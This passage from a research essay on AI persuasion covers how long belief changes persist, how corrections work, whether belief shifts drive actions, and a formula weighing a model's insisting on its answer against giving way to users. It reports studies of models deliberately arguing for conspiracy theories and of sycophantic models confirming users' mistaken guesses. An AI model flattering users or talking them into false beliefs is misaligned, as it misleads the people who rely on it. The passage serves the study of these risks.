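which gives *e* = 0.40. The same calculation for Palod and colleagues gives about 0.39. A model that is wrong less than about 40 percent of the time would therefore do better to argue for its answer alone, if both kinds of error cost the same. Search results without a verdict did better than two-sided arguments in Si and colleagues' experiment. They lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 19 points and of right ones by only 8, so they beat one-sided explanations once the model is wrong more than about 30 percent of the time.

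Most chatbots are probably right more often than that, but people don't dispute answers at random. The taxpayer objected because she had read about the change, and disputed answers are presumably wrong more often than others. It may therefore make more sense for a model to give both sides when a user objects than to do so by default. The model could explain why it believes the deadline is in October, add that a recent amendment would not appear in its training text, and suggest that she check the official notice.

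## How long the effect lasts, whether it can be corrected and whether people act on it

The taxpayer pays a penalty only if she still believes the deadline is in October when the real one passes on 30 September. Researchers collected most of the ratings described so far within minutes of a conversation, but some went back to the same people weeks or months later.

| Subject | Persuader | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
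|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | GPT-4 Turbo | 2 months | Nearly all |
| British policies | GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| US presidential candidates | Chatbots | About 1 month | About a third |
| British policies | Newer models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| British policies | Humans | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

The conspiracy figure comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. In their first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group. Two months after the conversation ended, belief had changed by an estimated 0.03 points, with an interval of about 2 points either way. About 14 percent of participants skipped the follow-up, but the effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed they had all returned to their original belief. Belief in conspiracy theories the model had not discussed also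 stayed slightly lower.

The effect on political opinions faded much faster. In the British studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that less than half of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the American election experiment, about one-third remained, according to Vargiu and Nai. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* also reports a weaker but still visible effect. Each chatbot had moved people by only about 1.4 points, so the remaining effect was about half a point.

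In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had talked to models, debaters or canvassers. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (interval −1.1 to 1.9). The models' lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 points. People from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up.

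These effects don't seem to fade at a constant rate. If 40 percent of an effect survived each month, 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01 percent, would remain after ten months, far below the 14 percent that the researchers measured. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and participants, but it suggests that most of the fading happens early and that a small part of the effect lasts. A few people who changed their minds permanently may account for that part. If one person in 25 stayed 48 points from where they began and everyone else returned to their original position, the average change would be 1.9 points.

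### Why some effects last longer

Costello and colleagues think their effect lasted because people took the evidence seriously. Psychologists call this the central route to persuasion, as opposed to the peripheral route, in which people respond to superficial cues or emotional appeals and soon return to their earlier views. The policy conversations were also full of evidence, but their effects faded. On this theory, a model's effects should also fade faster than a human's, because long, rapid replies leave people little time to think critically. But in the 2026 follow-up, the models kept at least as large a share of their effect as the humans did.

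A simpler explanation is that a conspiracy theory often depends on a few pieces of evidence. Someone who learns that a rod held up the flag on the moon has lost a reason to doubt the landings, and probably won't come across anything that restores it. An opinion on immigration depends on many considerations, and people hear new arguments in the news every week, so a short chat soon becomes a small part of what they have heard. No follow-up has tested this explanation. The effect on conspiracy beliefs may also be much smaller after ten months than after two.

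If the explanation is right, a belief about a filing deadline should last fairly well, since it concerns a single fact that people rarely discuss. But the conspiracy rebuttals were mostly true, so anything reliable that participants read later would tend to support them, whereas anything reliable that the taxpayer reads about the deadline will contradict the model.

Evidence on how long false beliefs last is hard to get, because researchers have a duty to correct people they have misled. Costello and colleagues ran experiments in which models argued for conspiracy theories. They corrected every misled participant before the session ended, so they could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted without correction.

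If the taxpayer talks to the model on 10 September, her false belief has to last only 20 days to do harm. Duration matters more for beliefs that guide repeated actions, such as how much of a medicine to take each day.

### Talking to the model again

Participants in the follow-ups had mostly discussed each subject once, but regular chatbot users may return to a subject many times. Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

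Suppose that each conversation moves someone by 10 points and that 40 percent of the accumulated change survives each month. With one conversation a month, the total change just after each one would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and would approach

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points.

The effect remaining just before each new conversation would approach 6.7 points. Under these assumptions, repetition keeps the effect from disappearing but doesn't let it grow without limit. Later conversations would probably add less than 10 points, because the person has already heard many of the arguments. But each reminder might also slow the fading.

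Honest mistakes are especially likely to recur. A model that learned the old deadline from its training text will probably give it every time the taxpayer asks, unless it can look up the current one. She may take the repetition as confirmation.

### Correcting a false belief

In the conspiracy experiments, the correction had two parts. Participants first read that the AI might have used false or made-up information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim.

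This worked well in the short term. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the model argued for the theory. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant whose belief about chemicals sprayed from planes had jumped to 99 ended at 10.

Participants who received a correction still believed their theory more than those who had heard the model argue only against it, who ended 12 or 13 points below their initial belief. The corrected participants may have still believed some of the misleading case. Rebutting a handful of false claims may also be less persuasive than arguing against the whole theory.

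Corrections often work only partly. People may keep relying on information after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In experiments that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report said a cupboard contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire. They did so less when the correction gave another cause, such as arson.

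The success of the corrective conversations is consistent with this research, because the experiments measured different things. Costello and colleagues asked people directly, a few minutes after the correction, whether the theory was true, whereas Johnson and Seifert asked questions that revealed what people were still assuming. Someone may rate a theory as false and still reason from parts of it. The corrective conversations also gave people other explanations to replace the false claims, for example that the trails behind planes are condensation.

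A correction would also give the taxpayer a replacement, the September date. She would probably accept it, but she might still remember the model's claim that amendments of this kind take effect a year later and apply it the next time a tax rule changes.

The bigger problem is that she may never receive a correction. Someone would have to know that the model's answer was wrong, find her, and tell her before she misses the deadline. This was easy in the experiments because the researchers had arranged the deception and the participants were still at their screens. The correcting model even had access to the instructions that had told the first one to mislead. After an unintended mistake there are no such instructions, and a second copy of the model would probably miss the error in the October date because it was trained on the same text. The developer may later fix the error for new users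 without contacting those who have already received the wrong answer, so the taxpayer could well first learn of it from the penalty notice.

### What people are willing to share

A lasting false belief may do little harm if people don't act on it. *Artificial Influence* (2023) cites the view that changing attitudes is often the most dangerous effect of persuasion, because attitudes closely reflect what people do. More recent experiments suggest that attitudes and actions are less closely linked than that.

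In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to the model, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to share it. The researchers counted how many people wrote a post supporting the theory and rated their chance of sharing it above 50.

After a model argued against the theory, the share of such people fell by 23.9 percentage points, while the share willing to post against the theory rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had much less effect on posting. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 each raised belief by more than 20 points, but they raised the share willing to post in support by only 8.8 and 8.5 percentage points, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro had no detectable effect on posting.

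People whose belief changed more still tended to change more in what they would share, with correlations of 0.41 when the model argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against. But arguing against a theory made people less willing to promote it even when their belief had not fallen. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about posting claims that may be false, partly because doing so can damage their reputation.

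The posts were imaginary, because having participants spread conspiracy theories would have been unethical, and people may behave differently on a real account. People's caution about sharing a claim also depends on recognising that it is doubtful, so the taxpayer would have little reason to hesitate before telling a friend that returns are due in October.

### Petitions and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured real behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

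The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus payment, or about 8p more.

Conversations that changed attitudes more did not reliably produce more signatures. The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of conversation. Across these 15 combinations, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

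These correlations compare types of conversation, not individual people, so someone whose opinion changed may still have been more likely to sign. They are also imprecise. The standard formula gives an interval of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so the true relationship could be fairly strong.

Telling the model to give plenty of information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it produced the smallest increase in signing, 16.2 points. Having people plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. How much people felt they had learned was closely related to the change in attitudes (r = 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but not to the change in signing (r = −0.15 and −0.16). The number of claims a model makes may therefore matter much less for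 getting people to act than for changing their opinions.

One reason may be that attitudes and actions changed in different people. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Lin and colleagues found something similar in the American election experiment. Preferences changed mainly among opponents, but only supporters clearly raised their rating of how likely they were to vote, by 2.4 points among Harris supporters and 2.6 among Trump supporters. The chatbots had different instructions for supporters and opponents, which may explain part of this contrast, and the pattern was less consistent in Canada and Poland.

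### When a change in belief leads to harm

An average change in opinion can therefore overstate or understate the effect on behavior. It overstated the effect of pro-conspiracy arguments on what people would post. It would have missed much of the effect on petition signing, because all eight strategies increased it, including some that did not detectably change attitudes.

What people believe predicts harm better when they have already decided to act and lack only a fact. The taxpayer already intends to file on time, so believing the wrong date is enough to make her late. The quiz takers were in a similar position because they wanted only the right answer. Signing a petition, by contrast, takes motivation as well as agreement, so a model can get more signatures from people who already agree.

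A taxpayer who misses a deadline because she believed a false claim still owes the penalty, even if she soon stops believing it. To estimate the harm in such cases, researchers would need to know how many people changed their plans and how many of them discovered the mistake in time.

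## The expected damage of insisting and the cost of giving way

The woman with the tax question pays the same penalty whether a model argues her out of the right date or agrees with her about a wrong one. Across many users, though, one error may do much more harm than the other, because they happen at different rates and affect different numbers of people. The quiz run by Liu and colleagues provides enough figures for a rough comparison, though the calculation below is ours.

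Suppose that a model always defends its answer, and compare its users with people who answer alone. The result depends on five quantities:

- *a* is the share of users who would be right on their own.
- *p* is the chance that the model is right.
- *g* is the net share of wrong users whom a correct argument corrects.
- *c* is the net share of right users whom a wrong argument misleads.
- *k* is the harm of losing a true belief divided by the benefit of gaining one.

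Insisting can help only when the model is right and the user is wrong. If they make their mistakes independently, this happens in a share *p*(1 − *a*) of cases. Insisting can do harm only in the reverse situation, which has a share of (1 − *p*)*a*. The net benefit per user is therefore

*p*(1 − *a*)*g* − *k*(1 − *p*)*ac*.

In the quiz, *a* was 70.2 percent. For Claude, *g* was 41 percent and *c* was 22 percent. The table applies these figures to 1,000 users of a model that is right 90 percent of the time.

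| Situation | Users | Share who change their answer | Users who change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right, user wrong | 268 | 41% | 110 corrected |
| Model wrong, user right | 70 | 22% | 15 misled |

If gaining a true belief and losing one matter equally (*k* = 1), insisting leaves about 95 more people with the right answer. Insisting does more harm than good if losing a true belief is more than about seven times as bad as gaining one is good (110 / 15 ≈ 7).

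Setting the net benefit to zero gives the break-even accuracy, which is how often a model must be right for its insistence to do more good than harm:

*p* = *kac* / (*kac* + (1 − *a*)*g*).

With *k* = 1, this is 55 percent for Claude, 68 percent for DeepSeek and 50 percent for the human persuaders. Claude's figure is above 50 percent even though its true arguments corrected a larger share of the people who started out wrong than its false arguments misled of those who started out right. About 70 people in 100 started out right, so false arguments could mislead more than twice as many people as true ones could correct.

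The better informed the users are, the more accurate the model has to be. If *g* and *c* stayed the same among users who are right 90 percent of the time, the break-even accuracy would rise from 55 to about 83 percent. The next table shows how bad losing a true belief can be, relative to the benefit of gaining one, before insisting does net harm.

| Model's accuracy | Highest *k* if 70% of users are right alone | Highest *k* if 90% of users are right alone |
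|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 15 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 80 | 21 |

In the tax example *k* is 1, because both errors lead to the same penalty. In other cases *k* depends on what the model claims. Insisting that a mushroom is poisonous may save a life if the model is right and make someone miss a meal if it is wrong, so *k* is close to zero. If the model insists that the mushroom is edible, *k* is very large. A model that is equally accurate about both claims should therefore defend the warning but readily drop the reassurance.

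### Only disagreements count

A user who already agrees with the model is neither corrected nor misled when it insists. We can therefore ask a narrower question: when a user and the model disagree and one of them is right, how often must it be the model? The answer no longer depends on *a*. Insistence pays if the model's share of those disputes is above

*kc* / (*kc* + *g*).

Two earlier experiments on honest mistakes allow the same calculation. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people read GPT-3.5's explanations, and in Chanda and colleagues', physicians saw answers from the medical system CORA.

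| Source of the arguments | Wrong users corrected | Right users misled | Disputes in which it must be right (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, in the quiz | 41% | 22% | 34% |
| DeepSeek, in the quiz | 34% | 23% | 41% |
| Humans, in the quiz | 26% | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5's explanations | 67% | 29% | 30% |
| CORA's answers | 64% | 35% | 36% |

In all five cases, people were roughly one and a half to two and a half times as likely to accept a correction as to give up a right answer. If losing a true belief is as bad as gaining one is good (*k* = 1), a model could therefore be wrong in most of its disputes and still do more good than harm by insisting. If losing a true belief is twice as bad (*k* = 2), the model must be right in about half of its disputes for insisting to do more good than harm.

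In the tax case, a model with 90 percent accuracy would be right in 79 percent of its disputes with the quiz takers (268 out of 338) if its errors were independent of theirs. That is far above any of these thresholds. But disputed answers are probably wrong more often than others, and a model that can't look up new rules may be right in far fewer than a third of the disputes about them. Nobody seems to have measured the share of disputes in which the model is right, which matters more to the taxpayer than its overall accuracy.

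### How much the quiz figures can bear

From the published standard errors, we estimate that the break-even of 55 percent could plausibly be anywhere from the low 40s to the high 60s. DeepSeek's could be anywhere from the low 50s to the low 80s, so the difference between the two models may be due to chance. Much of the uncertainty comes from the 180 people who worked alone. If they happened to do a little better than usual, the gains from true arguments would look too small and the losses from false ones too large.

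The choice of questions affects the break-even as much. Leaving out the 12 easiest questions, as Liu and colleagues did in one analysis, lowers it to about 42 percent.

The persuaders were also told to defend wrong answers, and an honest mistake may be more or less convincing than a lie. The results for GPT-3.5 and CORA suggest that the ratio of *c* to *g* is similar for honest mistakes. But neither experiment let people object and get a reply. Only 16 people read GPT-3.5's explanations on their own, and CORA's figures have no control group.

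The formula's assumption that people and the model err independently is also weak. Questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people working alone were right about 61 percent of the claims that GPT-3.5 judged correctly and 49 percent of those it got wrong. Fewer people can then be talked out of a right answer when the model errs, so insistence does less harm than the formula implies. It does more harm when a deadline has changed and the model gives the old one, because anyone who has read the notice has the right date.

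Each quiz question had only two answers, so one side of every disagreement had to be right, but outside a quiz both sides may be wrong. If the real deadline is in September, the user believes it is in November and the model insists on October, persuading the user only replaces one error with another. The formula counts this as no change, although filing one month late may be cheaper than filing two months late.

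Finally, the figures cover a single session. True corrections may outlast false beliefs, which would favour insisting. But quiz takers became less willing to follow Claude after apparently catching it defending a wrong answer, so a model that insists on a mistake may be less able to correct the same user later.

### What more persuasive power does

If a model's true and false arguments both become twice as effective, *g* and *c* double, and the net benefit doubles without changing sign. With the quiz figures, a model that is right 90 percent of the time would leave 190 more people in 1,000 with the right answer instead of 95, and one that is right 40 percent of the time would leave 84 fewer instead of 42. Greater persuasiveness can turn a benefit into a harm only if *c* grows faster than *g*, or if the model becomes less accurate as it becomes more persuasive.

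Equal growth can't continue forever, because neither share can exceed 100 percent. Claude's *g* could rise from 41 percent by a factor of about 2.4 and its *c* from 22 percent by a factor of about 4.6. If every user believed every argument, *g* and *c* would both be 1 and, with *k* = 1, the net benefit would be just

*p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*a* = *p* − *a*.

Today's models can be somewhat less accurate than their users and still help them on balance, because people resist false arguments better than true ones. If a model were perfectly persuasive, people could not resist its false arguments, so it would help only if it were right more often than its users.

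The quiz gives slight evidence of this. Claude's *g* was 1.6 times that of the human persuaders and its *c* was 1.9 times theirs, though the difference between those ratios could easily be chance. Replacing a human persuader with Claude added 4.4 points of accuracy when the argument was true and removed 7.3 when it was false, so the switch raises average accuracy only if the persuader is right more than 62 percent of the time.

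The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues don't show the same trend. GPT-4o was about as effective at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro together had larger effects, averaging about 20 points in each direction. Claude was more effective at promoting theories and Gemini at debunking them, so the newer models show no consistent difference between the two. However, these figures are average changes in belief, while *c* and *g* count people who switch sides. Debunking produced more of the large changes, which probably favours *g*.

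People who are easier to persuade seem to be moved more in both directions, by similar proportions. When Costello and colleagues sorted participants by how far a model was likely to move them, the gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter and 39.1 in the most movable. A model's accuracy therefore matters more for people who are easy to move, but the accuracy it needs to break even may be about the same.

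There is also reason to expect *g* to keep up. In the debate experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models beat human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. People who are right about a factual question usually know more about it, so extra persuasive power may have more effect on people who are wrong. This evidence is indirect because the debates were about policies with no right answer.

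The evidence on accuracy is more worrying. In the British studies, the most persuasive combination of settings was about 1.7 times as effective as the average condition, but the share of accurate claims fell by 14 percentage points. Suppose the model's final answers became less accurate by the same amount, from 90 to 76 percent, and *g* and *c* both rose by a factor of 1.7. With *k* = 1, the extra persuasion and the lost accuracy would almost exactly cancel out, and insisting would still leave about 95 more people in 1,000 with the right answer. With *k* = 3, insisting would go from a benefit equivalent to 65 extra right answers to a loss equivalent to 27.

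This example probably overstates the danger, because a model can support a correct conclusion with a wrong statistic. Larger models with the same training were also more persuasive and more accurate. But the example still shows that a moderate drop in accuracy can cancel the benefit of a large rise in persuasiveness. Developers who make a model more persuasive therefore need to check whether it has become less accurate.

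### What it costs to give way

In the example with 1,000 users, a model that gives way whenever a user objects avoids arguing 15 people into a false belief, but it also fails to correct 110.

Most models give way only sometimes. When a user expressed doubt, one of the small models in Lee's experiment abandoned 14 percent of its right answers and corrected 43 percent of its wrong ones. If the model in the example did the same, it would correct about 15 fewer people and mislead about 6.5 fewer, so reconsidering would do more good than harm only if *k* were above 2.3. The model is three times as likely to drop a wrong answer as a right one, but because it is 90 percent accurate, it has many more right answers to drop.

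Both estimates treat giving way the same as saying nothing, because the quiz compares persuasion with working alone. But a model that gives way usually tells users they are right, which may stop those who are wrong from finding the mistake on their own.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied a related problem using a version of a classic puzzle. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a hidden rule. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated how likely they were to be right, and received another set of numbers from GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but 2, 4 and 6 suggest narrower rules, such as "numbers that go up by two".

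In three groups, the researchers told the model how to choose its examples, and in a fourth they let it choose. The table shows how many people found the rule and how their confidence changed from the first round to the last.

| How GPT-5.1 chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
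| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked | 5.9% | +5.4 |

By default, the model had much the same effect as when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. People became slightly more confident, and few of them found the rule. In a fifth group, where the researchers told the model to flatter people, 11.8 percent found it.

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that such examples would mislead even a perfectly rational person who doesn't know how the model picked them. Suppose that "up by two" fits 100 possible sets of numbers and "any even numbers" fits 10,000, and that someone thinks the two rules equally likely. The set 8, 10, 12 is 100 times as probable under the narrow rule, so by Bayes' rule their confidence in it should rise from 50 to 99 percent. This would be sound if the model had drawn the set at random from everything the true rule allows. But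 the model chose the set to match the person's guess, so the example is no evidence of which rule is true.

Let *h* be a possible rule, *d*₀ the first example and *d*₁ the one the model picks to fit the user's guess. If people guess each rule as often as the first example makes it likely, then averaged over all of them,

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

The group as a whole gets no closer to the truth, but each person grows more certain of their own guess, including the minority who guessed correctly.

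The experiment doesn't directly measure the harm of giving way. Participants never disputed an answer, and no group worked without a model, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.1's usual behaviour was worse than having no model. The largest contrast, with the random-numbers group, was exploratory, and 16 percent of that group never gave a final confidence rating. Still, the model left people overconfident without having to state a falsehood, which suggests that agreeing with a user's error can also do harm.

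We can add this to the formula. Let *e* be the share of wrong users who would have discovered their mistake but don't because the model agreed with them. The benefit of insisting rather than giving way is then

*p*(1 − *a*)(*g* + *e*) − *k*(1 − *p*)*ac*.

If *e* were 20 percent, an invented figure, Claude's break-even accuracy would fall from 55 to 45 percent. Agreeing with users who are right can also make them less likely to abandon their belief later. The formula leaves out this benefit, which would push the break-even back up.

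A model that holds its position may also put people off. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested how its answers to factual questions held up against a user who kept arguing for another answer. It was right 82 percent of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 60 percent with no special instructions, and 9 percent when told to agree and validate. In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one version of the model. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the version without special instructions.

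The versions did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions, though people who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference. If people stop consulting a model that contradicts them, it can't correct them. That risk gives developers a reason to make disagreement more pleasant, but users' ratings are a poor guide to when the model should give way.

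### Whether persuasive power calls for restraint or candour

Researchers have drawn two different conclusions from models' ability to persuade people. One is that developers and governments should restrain the models' influence. *Artificial Influence*, by Burtell and Woodside, argues that persuasion can be dangerous even when nobody intends it. In 2022, for example, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google had not designed it to convince him. Burtell and Woodside also point out that companies have a commercial reason to prevent obvious falsehoods, which make a product look unreliable, but less reason to prevent plausible ones that users won't notice.

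Their larger fear is that people's beliefs will come to depend on a few machines. The formula doesn't capture this, because it adds up the harm to each user separately. A thousand accountants who each make a different mistake can correct one another, whereas a widely used model that has learned the old deadline will give it to everyone who asks. The average harm per user may be the same, but fewer people could notice the error.

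Burtell and Woodside don't claim to have a remedy. Almost anything can persuade someone, so a ban on persuasive AI would have to cover much of AI or leave large loopholes. Labels would help only partly, because a machine can persuade people who know it is a machine. They consider truthful AI, whose statements match reality, more promising. They distinguish it from honest AI, whose statements match what it has learned. The model that gives the October date is honest in this sense but not truthful, so training it to be honest would not fix the error.

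El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, make a narrower case for restraint. They distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information. In their view, manipulation harms people's autonomy whatever they end up believing. They favour precaution because nobody reviews most conversations with models.

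Their list of harmful mechanisms includes confident false statements, under the name "false authority", in the category they consider riskiest. It also includes flattery and agreeing with users' errors, as ways of building trust that a model could later abuse. Their argument therefore favours giving users reasons they can check, with no more confidence than the evidence supports, over giving way. Even that can do harm when the persuader lacks a crucial fact. For example, someone may have good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but not know about the child's allergy. A model that cites last year's tax statute in good faith can do harm in the same way.

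Persuasive power also makes it more valuable for a model to say when a user is wrong. The experiments on debunking conspiracy theories are the best evidence for this, and the formula shows why their results are so favourable. The participants in the original experiments believed theories that were mostly false, so *a* was close to zero and hardly anyone had a true belief to lose. If only 10 percent of users were right on their own, the quiz figures would give a break-even accuracy of about 6 percent. On these subjects, a model that gave way to be polite would lose nearly all the benefit to avoid a very small risk.

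Costello and colleagues, who include the researchers behind those experiments, now hold a more cautious version of this view. They warn that companies or others could use models' persuasiveness to mislead the public. But they conclude that developers can build models that favour the truth, with deliberate design and oversight, partly because instructing a model to be truthful weakened its false arguments but not its debunking.

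Their remedy works best where the model can already tell which side is true. A supporter of restraint could reply that the argument for candour rests on well-known falsehoods, where models are nearly always right and the chosen participants nearly always wrong. The taxpayer has the September notice in her hand, so she is right, and the model can't recognise its own claim as false. A supporter of candour could answer that many more people misread notices than catch a model using an outdated rule, and that these people need a model willing to contradict them. Researchers could test this by collecting disputes over recent changes and checking how often the model was right.
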